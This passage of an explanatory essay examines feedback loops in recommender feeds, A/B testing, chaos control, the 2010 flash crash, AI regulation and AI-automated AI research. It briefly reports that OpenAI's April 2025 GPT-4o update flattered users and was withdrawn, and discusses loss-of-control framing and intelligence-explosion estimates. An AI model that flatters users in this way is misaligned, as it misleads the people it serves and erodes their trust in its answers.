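Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their measures, which included hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

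When Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by a third, participants partly offset the change. They engaged with fewer like-minded posts in total, but with a larger share of those they still saw. The cut also removed few political posts, which made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed. About 55% of that user's political posts came from like-minded sources, so cutting these by a third removes only about one political post per hundred posts in the feed. The researchers also reduced non-political posts from like-minded sources, because such posts can carry political cues too.

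Critics have questioned the comparison between chronological feeds and Facebook's usual algorithm. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concludes that chronological feeds may not improve social media, so their failure to reduce polarisation doesn't rule out the usual algorithm as a cause. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had changed its usual algorithm around the election to reduce untrustworthy news. The control group may therefore have seen less of it than Facebook users normally did.

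A deeper objection concerns the network. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the trial of chronological feeds doesn't cover "general equilibrium" effects, such as changes in what people post. Suppose changing someone's own feed shifts their attitudes by a, and changing everyone else's feed shifts them by b, because politicians, publishers and friends then post differently. If a share s of all users is in the treatment group, then

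treatment group: a + b·s

control group: b·s

difference: a.

Changing the whole platform would shift attitudes by a + b, but b drops out of the trial's result however many people take part. In practice b hardly arises in the trial, because the 23,377 people were about one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States, and no party rewrites its posts for so few readers. The Polish party's estimate suggests that b may not be small, but nobody has measured it.

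The trials are therefore good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months, while everyone else's stays the same, has little effect on that person's politics. They don't show how the 2018 change affected public debate.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The people in the 2020 trials had already used Facebook or Instagram, most of them presumably for years. If the algorithm had influenced them early on and the influence had lasted, switching it off would not reveal that influence. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed.

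The researchers paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers worked without X's cooperation. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The table shows four of the results.

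| Feed before → feed during the experiment | Share of Republican policy priorities | Investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | Unfavourable to President Zelensky | Follows a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
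| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people towards more conservative positions on all of these questions. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of them, although that part of the experiment had three times as many participants. After seven weeks, the people who had switched to the algorithm gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along.

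Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithmic feed shifted attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations when all the questions on policy and current events were combined. That is about the smallest effect the trial of like-minded sources could rule out, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Hostility between parties didn't change in either study. The answers that did change at X were about current events, on which people may be easier to persuade.

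Changes in whom people follow probably explain the asymmetry. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did, and it favoured conservative posts. Users who switched it on began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Users who switched back would therefore have seen a different chronological feed from the one they had left.

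But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the experiment can't show directly that switching off fails to undo the effect. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the other users. Reweighting the sample for these differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for chronological users, switch it off again for half of them, and keep surveying both halves.

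Such a test would also need to be long. Lasting effects of this sort look like hysteresis, but a slow return to earlier behaviour would look the same at first. If people dropped 1% of their new accounts each week, they would still follow 93% of them after seven weeks and 59% after a year. The effect would be fading, but a seven-week experiment would not detect the change.

The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The finding comes from one platform during one summer. X can change its algorithm at any time without telling anyone, so switching the algorithm on today might have a different effect.

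### What A/B tests leave out

Companies rely on A/B tests because random assignment separates the effect of a change from everything else happening at the same time. In a feedback loop, an A/B test can miss most of the effect, and running it longer doesn't always help.

Suppose a new ranking rule directly adds one percentage point to the share of cooking videos, and the loop gain is 0.9. The company tries the rule on 1% of its users but retrains a single model on everyone's clicks. The test group is too small to affect that model much, so its share stays about one point above everyone else's however long the test runs. When the company launches the rule for everyone, the model learns from the altered clicks. The share is 1 point above its original level after the first round, 1.9 points after the second and 2.71 after the third, and it eventually settles 10 points above.

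The company could anticipate this by training a separate model on the test group's data alone, but that wouldn't show how video makers respond to a full launch. To measure their response, the company would have to change the system for whole communities at once, such as all the viewers and video makers in one country or language. This leaves far fewer units to compare, since an experiment across 20 countries has at most 20 independent observations, even if a billion people live in them.

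An A/B test also measures only what its designers chose to measure. OpenAI measured preference and daily use, and HH passed because it did well on both. Testing with more users would have made those figures more precise but would not have revealed the flattery. Only a handful of testers noticed it, and they had no figures to support their judgement. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches based on such judgements, even when A/B test results are good, and that it will add a test for sycophancy. The new test should catch a repeat of the April update, but the next unwanted trait may be one that nobody has thought to measure.

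The four cases also can't show how often changes to live systems go wrong. Both launches became famous because they went badly, and failures are more likely than successes to make the news. Suppose companies make 1,000 changes and 20 fail. If half of the failures but only 1% of the successes reach the news, readers will hear of ten failures and about ten successes, so about half of the changes they know about will have failed, when the true rate is 2%. YouTube's correction for familiar videos apparently did what its engineers intended, and they reported it in a technical paper. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, and the April update is the only one it is known to have withdrawn.

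News reports probably miss many slow failures too. GPT-4o's flattery was visible in a single answer, so users could post a screenshot of it the same day. Facebook's ranking rule was in use for more than three years before the public read what the company's researchers thought of it. If a user's feed gradually fills with different accounts, all of which she chose to follow, she may have nothing to complain about.

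## What makes a feedback loop controllable?

A feedback loop that is impossible to forecast can still be easy to keep steady. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small, well-timed pushes can stabilise a chaotic system. Such a system keeps passing close to fixed points and repeating cycles, where it would stay if nothing disturbed it. There are typically infinitely many of these, and all are unstable. The controller picks one, waits for the system to come near it, and then nudges the system back whenever it starts to leave.

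### Steadying the logistic map

With r = 3.9, the logistic map is chaotic:

x(t+1) = 3.9·x(t)·(1 − x(t)).

The logistic map x → 3.9x(1 − x) has a fixed point at 2.9/3.9, or about 0.744. The gain there is 2 − 3.9 = −1.9, so a small error changes sign and nearly doubles in size each round.

Suppose the controller can't move x directly but can change r a little in each round. Near the fixed point, raising r by Δ raises the next value of x by about 0.19·Δ. If e is the distance from the fixed point, then

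e(t+1) ≈ −1.9·e(t) + 0.19·Δ(t).

The right-hand side is zero when Δ is about 10 times e. If x is 0.005 too high, the controller raises r by 0.05, and the next error is about 0.0002 instead of nearly 0.01. The controller raises r when x is too high because the map overshoots, and without the correction the next value would be too low.

If r may change by at most 0.08, the controller can correct only errors below 0.008, so it has to wait until x comes that close. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) reports a simulation with this limit, in which the map drove a model of a vibrating object. The motion became regular roughly 70 rounds after the control was switched on. After the control was switched off, the motion stayed regular for about 50 more rounds and then became chaotic. A computer's rounding error takes about that long to become visible if it grows by a factor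 of 1.9 each round. The control had not made the fixed point stable, so it had to stay on to keep the motion regular.

Ott and colleagues point out that the user doesn't need the system's equations, because past measurements are enough to locate the fixed point and estimate how the system responds nearby. By August 1990, experimenters had used the method this way on a physical system. Chaos can even make control easier. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that small pushes barely change a system that has settled into a stable cycle, whereas a chaotic system offers many cycles to choose from.

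But small pushes can only hold the system in a state that it could already sustain. To keep x at 0.6, the controller would have to lower r to 2.5 and leave it there. This is a large change, but the gain at the new fixed point is −0.5, so the loop then settles without supervision. Penalising large predictions and keeping real data in the training set also lower the gain of a retraining loop, so an operator who can make such a change doesn't need to watch the loop as closely.

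### The same push, one round late

Now suppose the controller uses the same rule, but each measurement reaches it one round late. The table shows how an error of one thousandth changes under the approximate equation above, if we ignore the limit on r.

| Round | Error with no pushes (thousandths) | Pushes on time | Pushes one round late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
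| 2 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | −6.9 | 0.0 | −14.1 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 37.2 |

With the late pushes, errors follow e(t+1) = −1.9·e(t) + 1.9·e(t−1). In the long run they grow by a factor of 2.6 per round, faster than the factor of 1.9 without any pushes.

Claussen (2002), in *Stability borders of feedback control of delayed measured systems*, worked out that if measurements are τ rounds late, a retuned push proportional to the last known error can hold the system only if the size of the system's gain is below 1 + 1/τ. For a delay of one round the limit is 2, so a system with a gain of −1.9 can just be held. Because the error changes sign every round, the controller must now push the other way, lowering r by about 5 times the old error, and errors still shrink by only about 5% a round. For a delay of two rounds the limit is 1.5, so no push of this kind can hold the system.

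Delay also leaves less room for mistakes about how the system responds. With fresh measurements, any push between about 5 and 15 times the error will stabilise the map, so a crude estimate is enough. With measurements one round old, the push must be between −4.7 and −5.2 times the error, a range twenty times narrower. Claussen notes that a controller can do better if it keeps a record of its own recent pushes, just as the beer-game players could have done better by counting the beer on order. But it still can't respond to a disturbance it hasn't yet measured.

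A company may also not know where its unstable fixed point is. It could then react to the change between successive measurements instead of the distance from that point. According to Claussen's formulas, this works for gains between −3 and −1 when the measurements are current, but only between −1.67 and −1 when they are one round late. With a gain of −1.9 and late measurements, the company would have to know the fixed point or measure faster.

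Control of this kind therefore depends on a recent measurement, a rough model of how the system responds near the target, enough power to correct its course, and a state that is still close to the target. Random disturbances can push the system too far away for the available power to bring it back. Ott and colleagues found that if noise is usually small, the system stays near its target but occasionally escapes, wanders chaotically for a while, and has to be brought under control again.

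In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) want to apply this approach inside generative models. They argue that engineers made jet engines safe without understanding everything about them, by measuring a few relevant quantities and correcting them. Retraining corrects a model slowly, so they propose controllers that also act while the model is producing its answer, which would shorten the delay considerably. Developers would still have to identify which quantities matter, and they can miss one, as OpenAI did when it didn't think to test GPT-4o for flattery.

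### Requisite variety and four parts of control

The limit on r is an example of a more general condition that the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*. He argued in 1956 that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter. Correcting an error of 0.02 in the logistic map takes a push of 0.2, which a controller limited to 0.08 cannot make.

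Ashby's condition, requisite variety, is one of four conditions for control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count. To be in control, a person or organisation must also be able to set and change goals, have a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and have parts whose goals don't work against its own.

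Variety includes timing as well as strength. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year can't keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater is. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. OpenAI could have held back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o when some of its staff had doubts, but launched it anyway.

On this account, people can lose control because of AI even if no AI gains control. Chin and colleagues mention courts flooded with AI-generated evidence and journals flooded with fake submissions. If a journal's editors can check 100 papers a month and 300 arrive, two thirds go unchecked, even if each fake would be easy to spot. The editors are as capable as before, but there are now more disturbances than they can handle.

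More variety isn't always better. A delivery company that lets its drivers choose their own routes can cope with more road closures, but the drivers also gain more ways to pursue goals the company doesn't share. It may be enough to control the whole without controlling each part, as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep.

Watson and Brezovec object that outsiders can disturb a social system but never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternative Watson and Brezovec recommend, observing how the system works and shaping its conditions, is itself close to control. That seems right, and much of the dispute is about the word "control". A different weakness is that the framework leaves "plausibly" and "reliably" to be judged case by case, so people can use it to find what a regulator lacks but not to determine in advance how much would be enough.

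### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an event known as the flash crash. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), examined the causes and released joint findings on 30 September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes those findings.

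A fund manager used a program to sell E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. It aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It used up the available buyers, and high-frequency trading programs then bought contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

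Such a rule can run away if contracts are resold often enough. If each contract that the fund sells changes hands n times within a minute, each sale adds n contracts to the volume, and the gain is 0.09·n. With five trades per contract, the gain is 0.45 and the rate of selling settles, but with twelve it is 1.08 and the rate keeps rising. The program set its rate of selling by volume, which normally indicates how much the market can absorb, but here much of the volume came from traders reselling the same contracts.

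FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official figures. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, the fund sold about 35,000 contracts. Fundamental sellers, who want to reduce their holdings rather than trade in and out, sold about 80,000 in all, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28, with the price at its low for the day, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order could be carried out. When trading resumed, the selling pressure eased, more buyers came in and the price began to rise. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on the original seller stopping.

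The five-second pause was long for programs that trade in milliseconds. It interrupted the selling but let traders see prices and place new orders, so buyers could return before the next sale pushed the price down further. People outside the loop also had a reason to buy, because the companies in the index had not lost a corresponding part of their value in a few minutes. But this was a single event with nothing to compare it to, and the price might have started rising again without the pause.

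A pause on only one market may not help. At about the time the E-Mini began to recover, buyers became scarce in individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule for slowing trading in a share when its price moved sharply, but other exchanges did not. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, the regulators' preliminary hypothesis was that this mismatch made the problem worse because orders could go to the other exchanges. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the exchanges' goals were not aligned. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring all US markets to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

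Slower loops need longer pauses. Switching off a chatbot for five seconds won't change a belief that its user has built up over weeks, and a recommender could stop for a day without affecting the accounts its users already follow. A pause also can't undo a change once the system has passed a tipping point. And if everyone responds to the same signal, there may be no one outside the loop to step in as the buyers did.

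### Guarantees for whole populations

A regulator may not need to control each person's path if everyone's long-run prospects are acceptable. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) build a standard on this idea in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*. *Equal treatment* means that an AI system gives everyone the same information in one pass through the loop. *Equal impact* means that everyone's average outcome over time settles at the same value, regardless of the starting state.

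The two can conflict. Suppose a lender offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted. This is equal treatment, but people with low incomes will default more often on a loan of that size and then lose access to credit. A limit of three times a person's salary treats people differently, but it may let more of them repay and build a good record.

The required long-run averages exist if people can get from any state to any other and their movements between states are not locked into a fixed rhythm. Suppose 5% of people with access to credit lose it each year, and 10% of those without it regain it. In the long run, each person has access for 0.10/(0.05 + 0.10), or two thirds, of the time, whether or not they started with it. If the lender never reviews its first decision, each person has access either all of the time or none of it, depending on their starting state.

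A guarantee about the long run can be of little use within a lifetime. If the rates of losing and regaining credit in the example are both ten times lower, the long-run average is still two thirds, but about 74% of the initial gap between the two groups remains after 20 years, compared with 4% under the original rates. The long-run average can also be bad. If only 1% of people without credit regain it each year and 5% of those with credit lose it, everyone has credit for only a sixth of the time in the long run.

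Control itself can destroy these guarantees. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2019 result about controllers with *integral action*, which keep adjusting until the total is exactly on target. Suppose an operator needs one of two factories to run at any time. Whichever factory is running, the total is right, so the controller changes nothing. Which factory gets the work may therefore depend forever on which one was running at the start.

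Zhou and colleagues tested their approach in simulations of 1,000 US households applying for mortgages, with incomes drawn from census data for 2002 to 2020. Average default rates for Black, white and Asian households fell towards a similar level. This is weak evidence of equal impact, because the simulation counted a default only when a household had received a loan. Default rates can be equal while some groups get far fewer loans. The lender's decisions also had no effect on anyone's later income, so the simulation left out one of the main ways being refused credit could do lasting harm.

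### Warning signs and false alarms

A controller is most likely to succeed if it detects trouble while the system is still near its target. Before many tipping points, the gain rises towards 1, so successive measurements become more alike and random shocks accumulate into larger swings. In a loop with gain g and independent shocks of typical size 1, the correlation between one round and the next is g, and the typical deviation is 1/√(1 − g²), which grows from 1.7 at a gain of 0.8 to 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99.

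These signs are hard to detect in short records. Suppose the gain rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and an analyst estimates the rise from 50 weeks of data before the change and 50 weeks after. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the rise. Halving that error would take about eight years of data in all, and the developers would probably have changed the system by then.

False alarms have other causes too. Larger outside shocks, such as an unusually turbulent election year, increase the swings even if the gain stays the same. And if tipping points are rare, most alarms will be false even with a fairly good test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 loops are approaching a tipping point, and the test detects 80% of these but also gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. It then produces 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Some changes also come without warning because there is no gradual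 approach to detect, such as when a company introduces a discount large enough to tip a community in a single day.

An operator can get better information by giving the system small random pushes and timing its recovery, because the operator then knows when each disturbance happened and how large it was. The operator can also keep a *holdout group*, a random set of users who stay on the old system. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined effect of many small changes, which separate tests could miss. If the group receives no personal recommendations, its choices also provide data that the model has shaped less directly. The operator has to choose the group before the new system reaches anyone, because the experiment on X suggests that switching people back later may not restore their old feeds.

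*Staged release*, which gives the new system to more and more users, can give false reassurance, but it can also reveal the gain. Suppose a new ranking rule directly adds one percentage point of long videos to the feeds it controls. Video makers respond by making more long videos, and the strength of their response is proportional to the share of the audience under the rule. If the rule controlled everyone's feed, the gain would be 1.1.

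| Share of viewers under the rule | Gain | Extra long videos, once settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011 | 1.01 points |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 0.55 | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 0.88 | 8.3 points |
| 100% | 1.1 | never settles |

The effect settles at every stage before the last. But an operator who waits at 50% can see that it has grown from 1 point to 2.2, which implies a gain of 1 − 1/2.2, or about 0.55. Doubling the audience would double the gain to 1.1, and the effect would no longer settle, so the operator should stop at 50%. The calculation assumes that the makers respond proportionally, and the operator has to let the effect settle before measuring it. If the makers need three months to respond, the effect takes about a year to get within a tenth of its final level at the 50% stage, and four and a half years at the 80% stage.

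### Legal duties and advice to regulators

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to deal with some feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The proposal for the Act, which Zhou and colleagues quote, required developers to address biased outputs that return as inputs, using "appropriate mitigation measures". The final 2024 text also requires them to eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

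The clause deals with biased outputs, so it doesn't clearly cover a loop that makes people more dependent or their tastes more alike. It also leaves out an ordinary video recommender, because choosing videos isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The clause sets no limit on the gain or on how late a correction may come, so a developer could have mitigation measures in place without knowing whether they stabilise the loop.

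Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, criticise another part of the Act, its definition of systemic risk in terms of effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable", because failures that spread through connected systems are often hard to foresee. They recommend that regulators keep adapting rules to new information, be able to act early and on a large scale, and sometimes act before the evidence is complete. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when interim tests show a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results.

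The main argument for early precautions is that the harm from waiting can multiply, while the burden of precautions usually only adds up. If a harm doubles every month, it is 32 times as large after five months. A precaution that prevented this growth would be worthwhile even if its burden were as large as the original harm and only about one alarm in 30 were real. If the harm would level off at twice its original size, the same precaution would prevent only as much harm as it imposed, so it would break even only if every alarm were real. The argument is therefore strongest for loops with a gain above 1, but a regulator acting early often won't know whether a loop's gain is that high.

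Kolt and colleagues support their advice with comparisons to pandemics, climate policy and financial regulation. A lockdown works best before a disease has spread widely, but that doesn't show that early rules work for AI. Kolt and colleagues also offer no test showing that regulators who followed these principles did better than others. They say future work will have to examine particular settings.

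Adaptive rules also form a feedback loop with its own delay. Suppose a regulator adjusts its rules every month in proportion to a harm that would otherwise double every six months. Claussen's condition implies that the regulator can barely control the harm if its figures are eight months old. If they are nine months old, no strength of response will work unless the regulator also accounts for the corrections it has already made.

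## What do feedback loops imply for forecasts of the long-term future?

Anyone who acts for the sake of people in the distant future has to rely on a forecast, because nobody alive today can correct an effect that arrives in a thousand years the way a regulator can correct this month's mistake when the figures come in. That forecast depends on how the feedback loops in between affect a small change.

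### What becomes of a small action

The effect of a small action can fade over time. In the simple loop with a gain of 0.95, only 0.004% of the deviation it causes is left after 200 rounds. If each round is a year, a forecaster looking two centuries ahead can ignore the action.

The effect of a small nudge can also grow in a direction that nobody can foresee. In the chaotic logistic map, a nudge of a billionth completely changes the value of x at round 50, but that round is past the prediction horizon, so nobody can tell whether the nudge will make x higher or lower.

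The action can also determine which of several lasting states the system reaches, as the slightly larger discount on the messaging app or an extra red ball in a new Pólya's urn can. In such cases, a forecaster may know which outcome the action makes more likely without knowing which will happen.

The same action can have any of these outcomes, depending on when someone takes it and how long the "lasting" states actually persist. Suppose a reform has a 1% chance each year of being ended by a war, an invention or a new government. It then has a 37% chance of surviving a century and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chances are 90% and 37%. The two risks give very different forecasts for a thousand years, but history offers little help in telling which one applies, because a single reform is only about 2.5 times as likely to survive a century under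 the lower risk as under the higher one.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers have argued about the ethical side of this problem for decades. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, a century before Christ, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman thinks most acts are like this to some degree, because they slightly change when people meet and conceive children, and so who is born, who those people meet, and so on. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If it is true, and the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total, people have almost no idea which of their acts are right.

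Some effects, such as changes in who is born, don't seem to fade with time. An older reply from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, that remote effects die away like ripples on a pond, would be true if history were a stable loop with one fixed point.

A better reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Suppose helping a stranger across the road does 1 unit of foreseeable good, and its distant effects are equally likely to be 1,000 units of good or 1,000 of harm. The expected benefit is still 1 unit, even though the act will turn out badly about half the time. Lenman objects that ignorance alone doesn't entitle anyone to treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

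Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defends the cancelling argument in cases like this one. For every story in which helping the stranger leads to a disaster, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. Chaos gives this reply some support. In the logistic map, a tiny nudge changes when x is low, but not how often it is low in the long run. Someone who knows the starting state only roughly would make the same forecast for a distant round with or without the nudge.

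But Greaves argues that in many important decisions, there may be some reason to expect an act to have systematically better long-run effects, some reason to expect systematically worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this *complex cluelessness*. A charity that prevents deaths from malaria may also change the size of the future population, and people disagree about whether that would be good. The reasons on each side are different, so we shouldn't expect them to cancel exactly, and even a slight imbalance can matter. In the example of the stranger, a 50.1% chance that the distant effects are good raises the expected benefit from 1 to 3, while a 49.9% chance lowers it to −1.

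Complex cluelessness seems most likely when an action can affect which lasting state a system reaches. If a government delays one AI company by six months, engineers might have time to build better safeguards, or a less careful rival might take the lead. Both effects would be more than accidents of timing, so it would be a mistake to ignore them and count only the immediate costs.

One response is to settle on a best-guess probability anyway, as doctors and investors have to. This always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on a tenth of a percentage point that is more or less made up. Another response is to use a range of probabilities. If the range is 49.9% to 50.1%, the expected benefit lies between −1 and 3, and the theory no longer determines whether to act. Lenman takes the problem as a reason to reject consequentialism. However, any ethical view that gives weight to other people's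 welfare needs some account of why distant effects matter less or don't matter at all.

Choosing actions that people can later reverse is more practical and fits what we know about control. This works only while somebody can still measure the effects and respond to them. It also does not settle what to do when waiting also has irreversible effects, for example because a rival gains a lead that nobody can close.

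### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now help with AI research, which produces better AI systems. A central question about this loop is whether a small lead fades or grows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two such researchers. Progress then speeds up if the next doubling takes fewer than four papers and slows down if it takes more. If it takes three, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if it takes six, they need three months.

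The general version is a standard model from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ.

Here A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, E is proportional to A, and so

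growth rate of A = c·A^(λ−β), where c is a constant.

The key quantity is r = λ/β, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. When β is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table gives times as multiples of the first doubling time.

| r | Second doubling alone | First 10 doublings | First 20 doublings | First 30 doublings |
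|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | 101 | 424 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Thirty doublings make software about a billion times better. If the first takes a month, all thirty take less than eight months when r is 1.2 and about 35 years when r is 0.8. But the second doubling takes 26 days when r is 1.2 and 34 days when r is 0.8, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. A gain near 1 causes the same problem in the simple loop. The exact times also depend on β. Forethought's examples fix λ at 1 instead, so thirty doublings take about 9 times as long as the first when r is 1.2 and about 950 times as long when r is 0.8.

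In the same model, the effect of a head start depends on r. Suppose two companies have the same hardware and learn nothing from each other, and one starts with software that is 10% better. If r is 0.8, its lead falls to 2.4% by the time the other company's software has doubled ten times, and to 0.6% after twenty doublings. If r is 1.2, the lead grows to 48% after ten doublings, and after twenty the leader's software is six times as good. Real companies copy each other's methods, which would shrink the lead in both cases. But depending partly on r, the six-month delay could still be a temporary inconvenience or decide which company dominates.

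The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because physical limits eventually stop software from improving. Forethought sees no good reason to think those limits lie just above the level of a human researcher.

### Published estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used staff numbers at leading laboratories. The second paper also measured progress mainly by the computing power needed to run a model at a given standard, rather than to train it, because the power needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers fit on the same hardware. Efficiency by this measure grew at a rate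 of 0.92 a year and staff numbers at 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several fields, plus an allowance for gains the data miss | none given | about 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, with fixed hardware | The same, adjusted by judgement | none given | about 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
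| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running costs and laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Forethought's are informed guesses, Ho and Whitfill's are 90% intervals and Tadepalli's is a 95% interval. Tadepalli also lists an older estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are better.

Most of the central values are above 1, which favours acceleration. Chan and colleagues calculate that if Ho and Whitfill's averages held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Progress would then be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

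But the data are poor, as Ho and Whitfill stress. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas that came from computer vision, and counting a laboratory's staff leaves out the academics whose work it used. These omissions could make the estimates too high or too low. A more serious problem is that all the estimates come from a period when computing power was growing very fast. If new hardware made some of the software improvements possible, r would be lower on a fixed stock of hardware, which is the case the model describes.

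### Scarce computing power and slow experiments

Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input and labour for one third. If only labour grows, the effective r is a third of the measured r. That lowers an r of 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all their estimates below 1. With the averages that Chan and colleagues used, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time.

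Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. The reply works only if experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models, and Chan and colleagues say the evidence on this is mixed. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing it directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much having less slows them down.

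Experiments also take time, no matter how many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Forethought suggests that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. But suppose every doubling requires a month of waiting that no one can shorten, on top of the times in the table. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, thirty doublings would then take about 38 months instead of eight. Progress would settle at nearly one doubling a month instead of exploding, though that would still be a thousandfold improvement in less than a year.

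Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Tadepalli finds that acceleration then requires AI both to take on new tasks and to become more efficient. If it can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people slow the rest of the research, and if it takes them on without becoming more efficient, the same hardware has to cover more work. He puts the returns on new tasks at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. The returns on new tasks and on efficiency both exceeded 1 in 49% of his 200,000 random draws from the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result.

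### How much research AI does in late 2026

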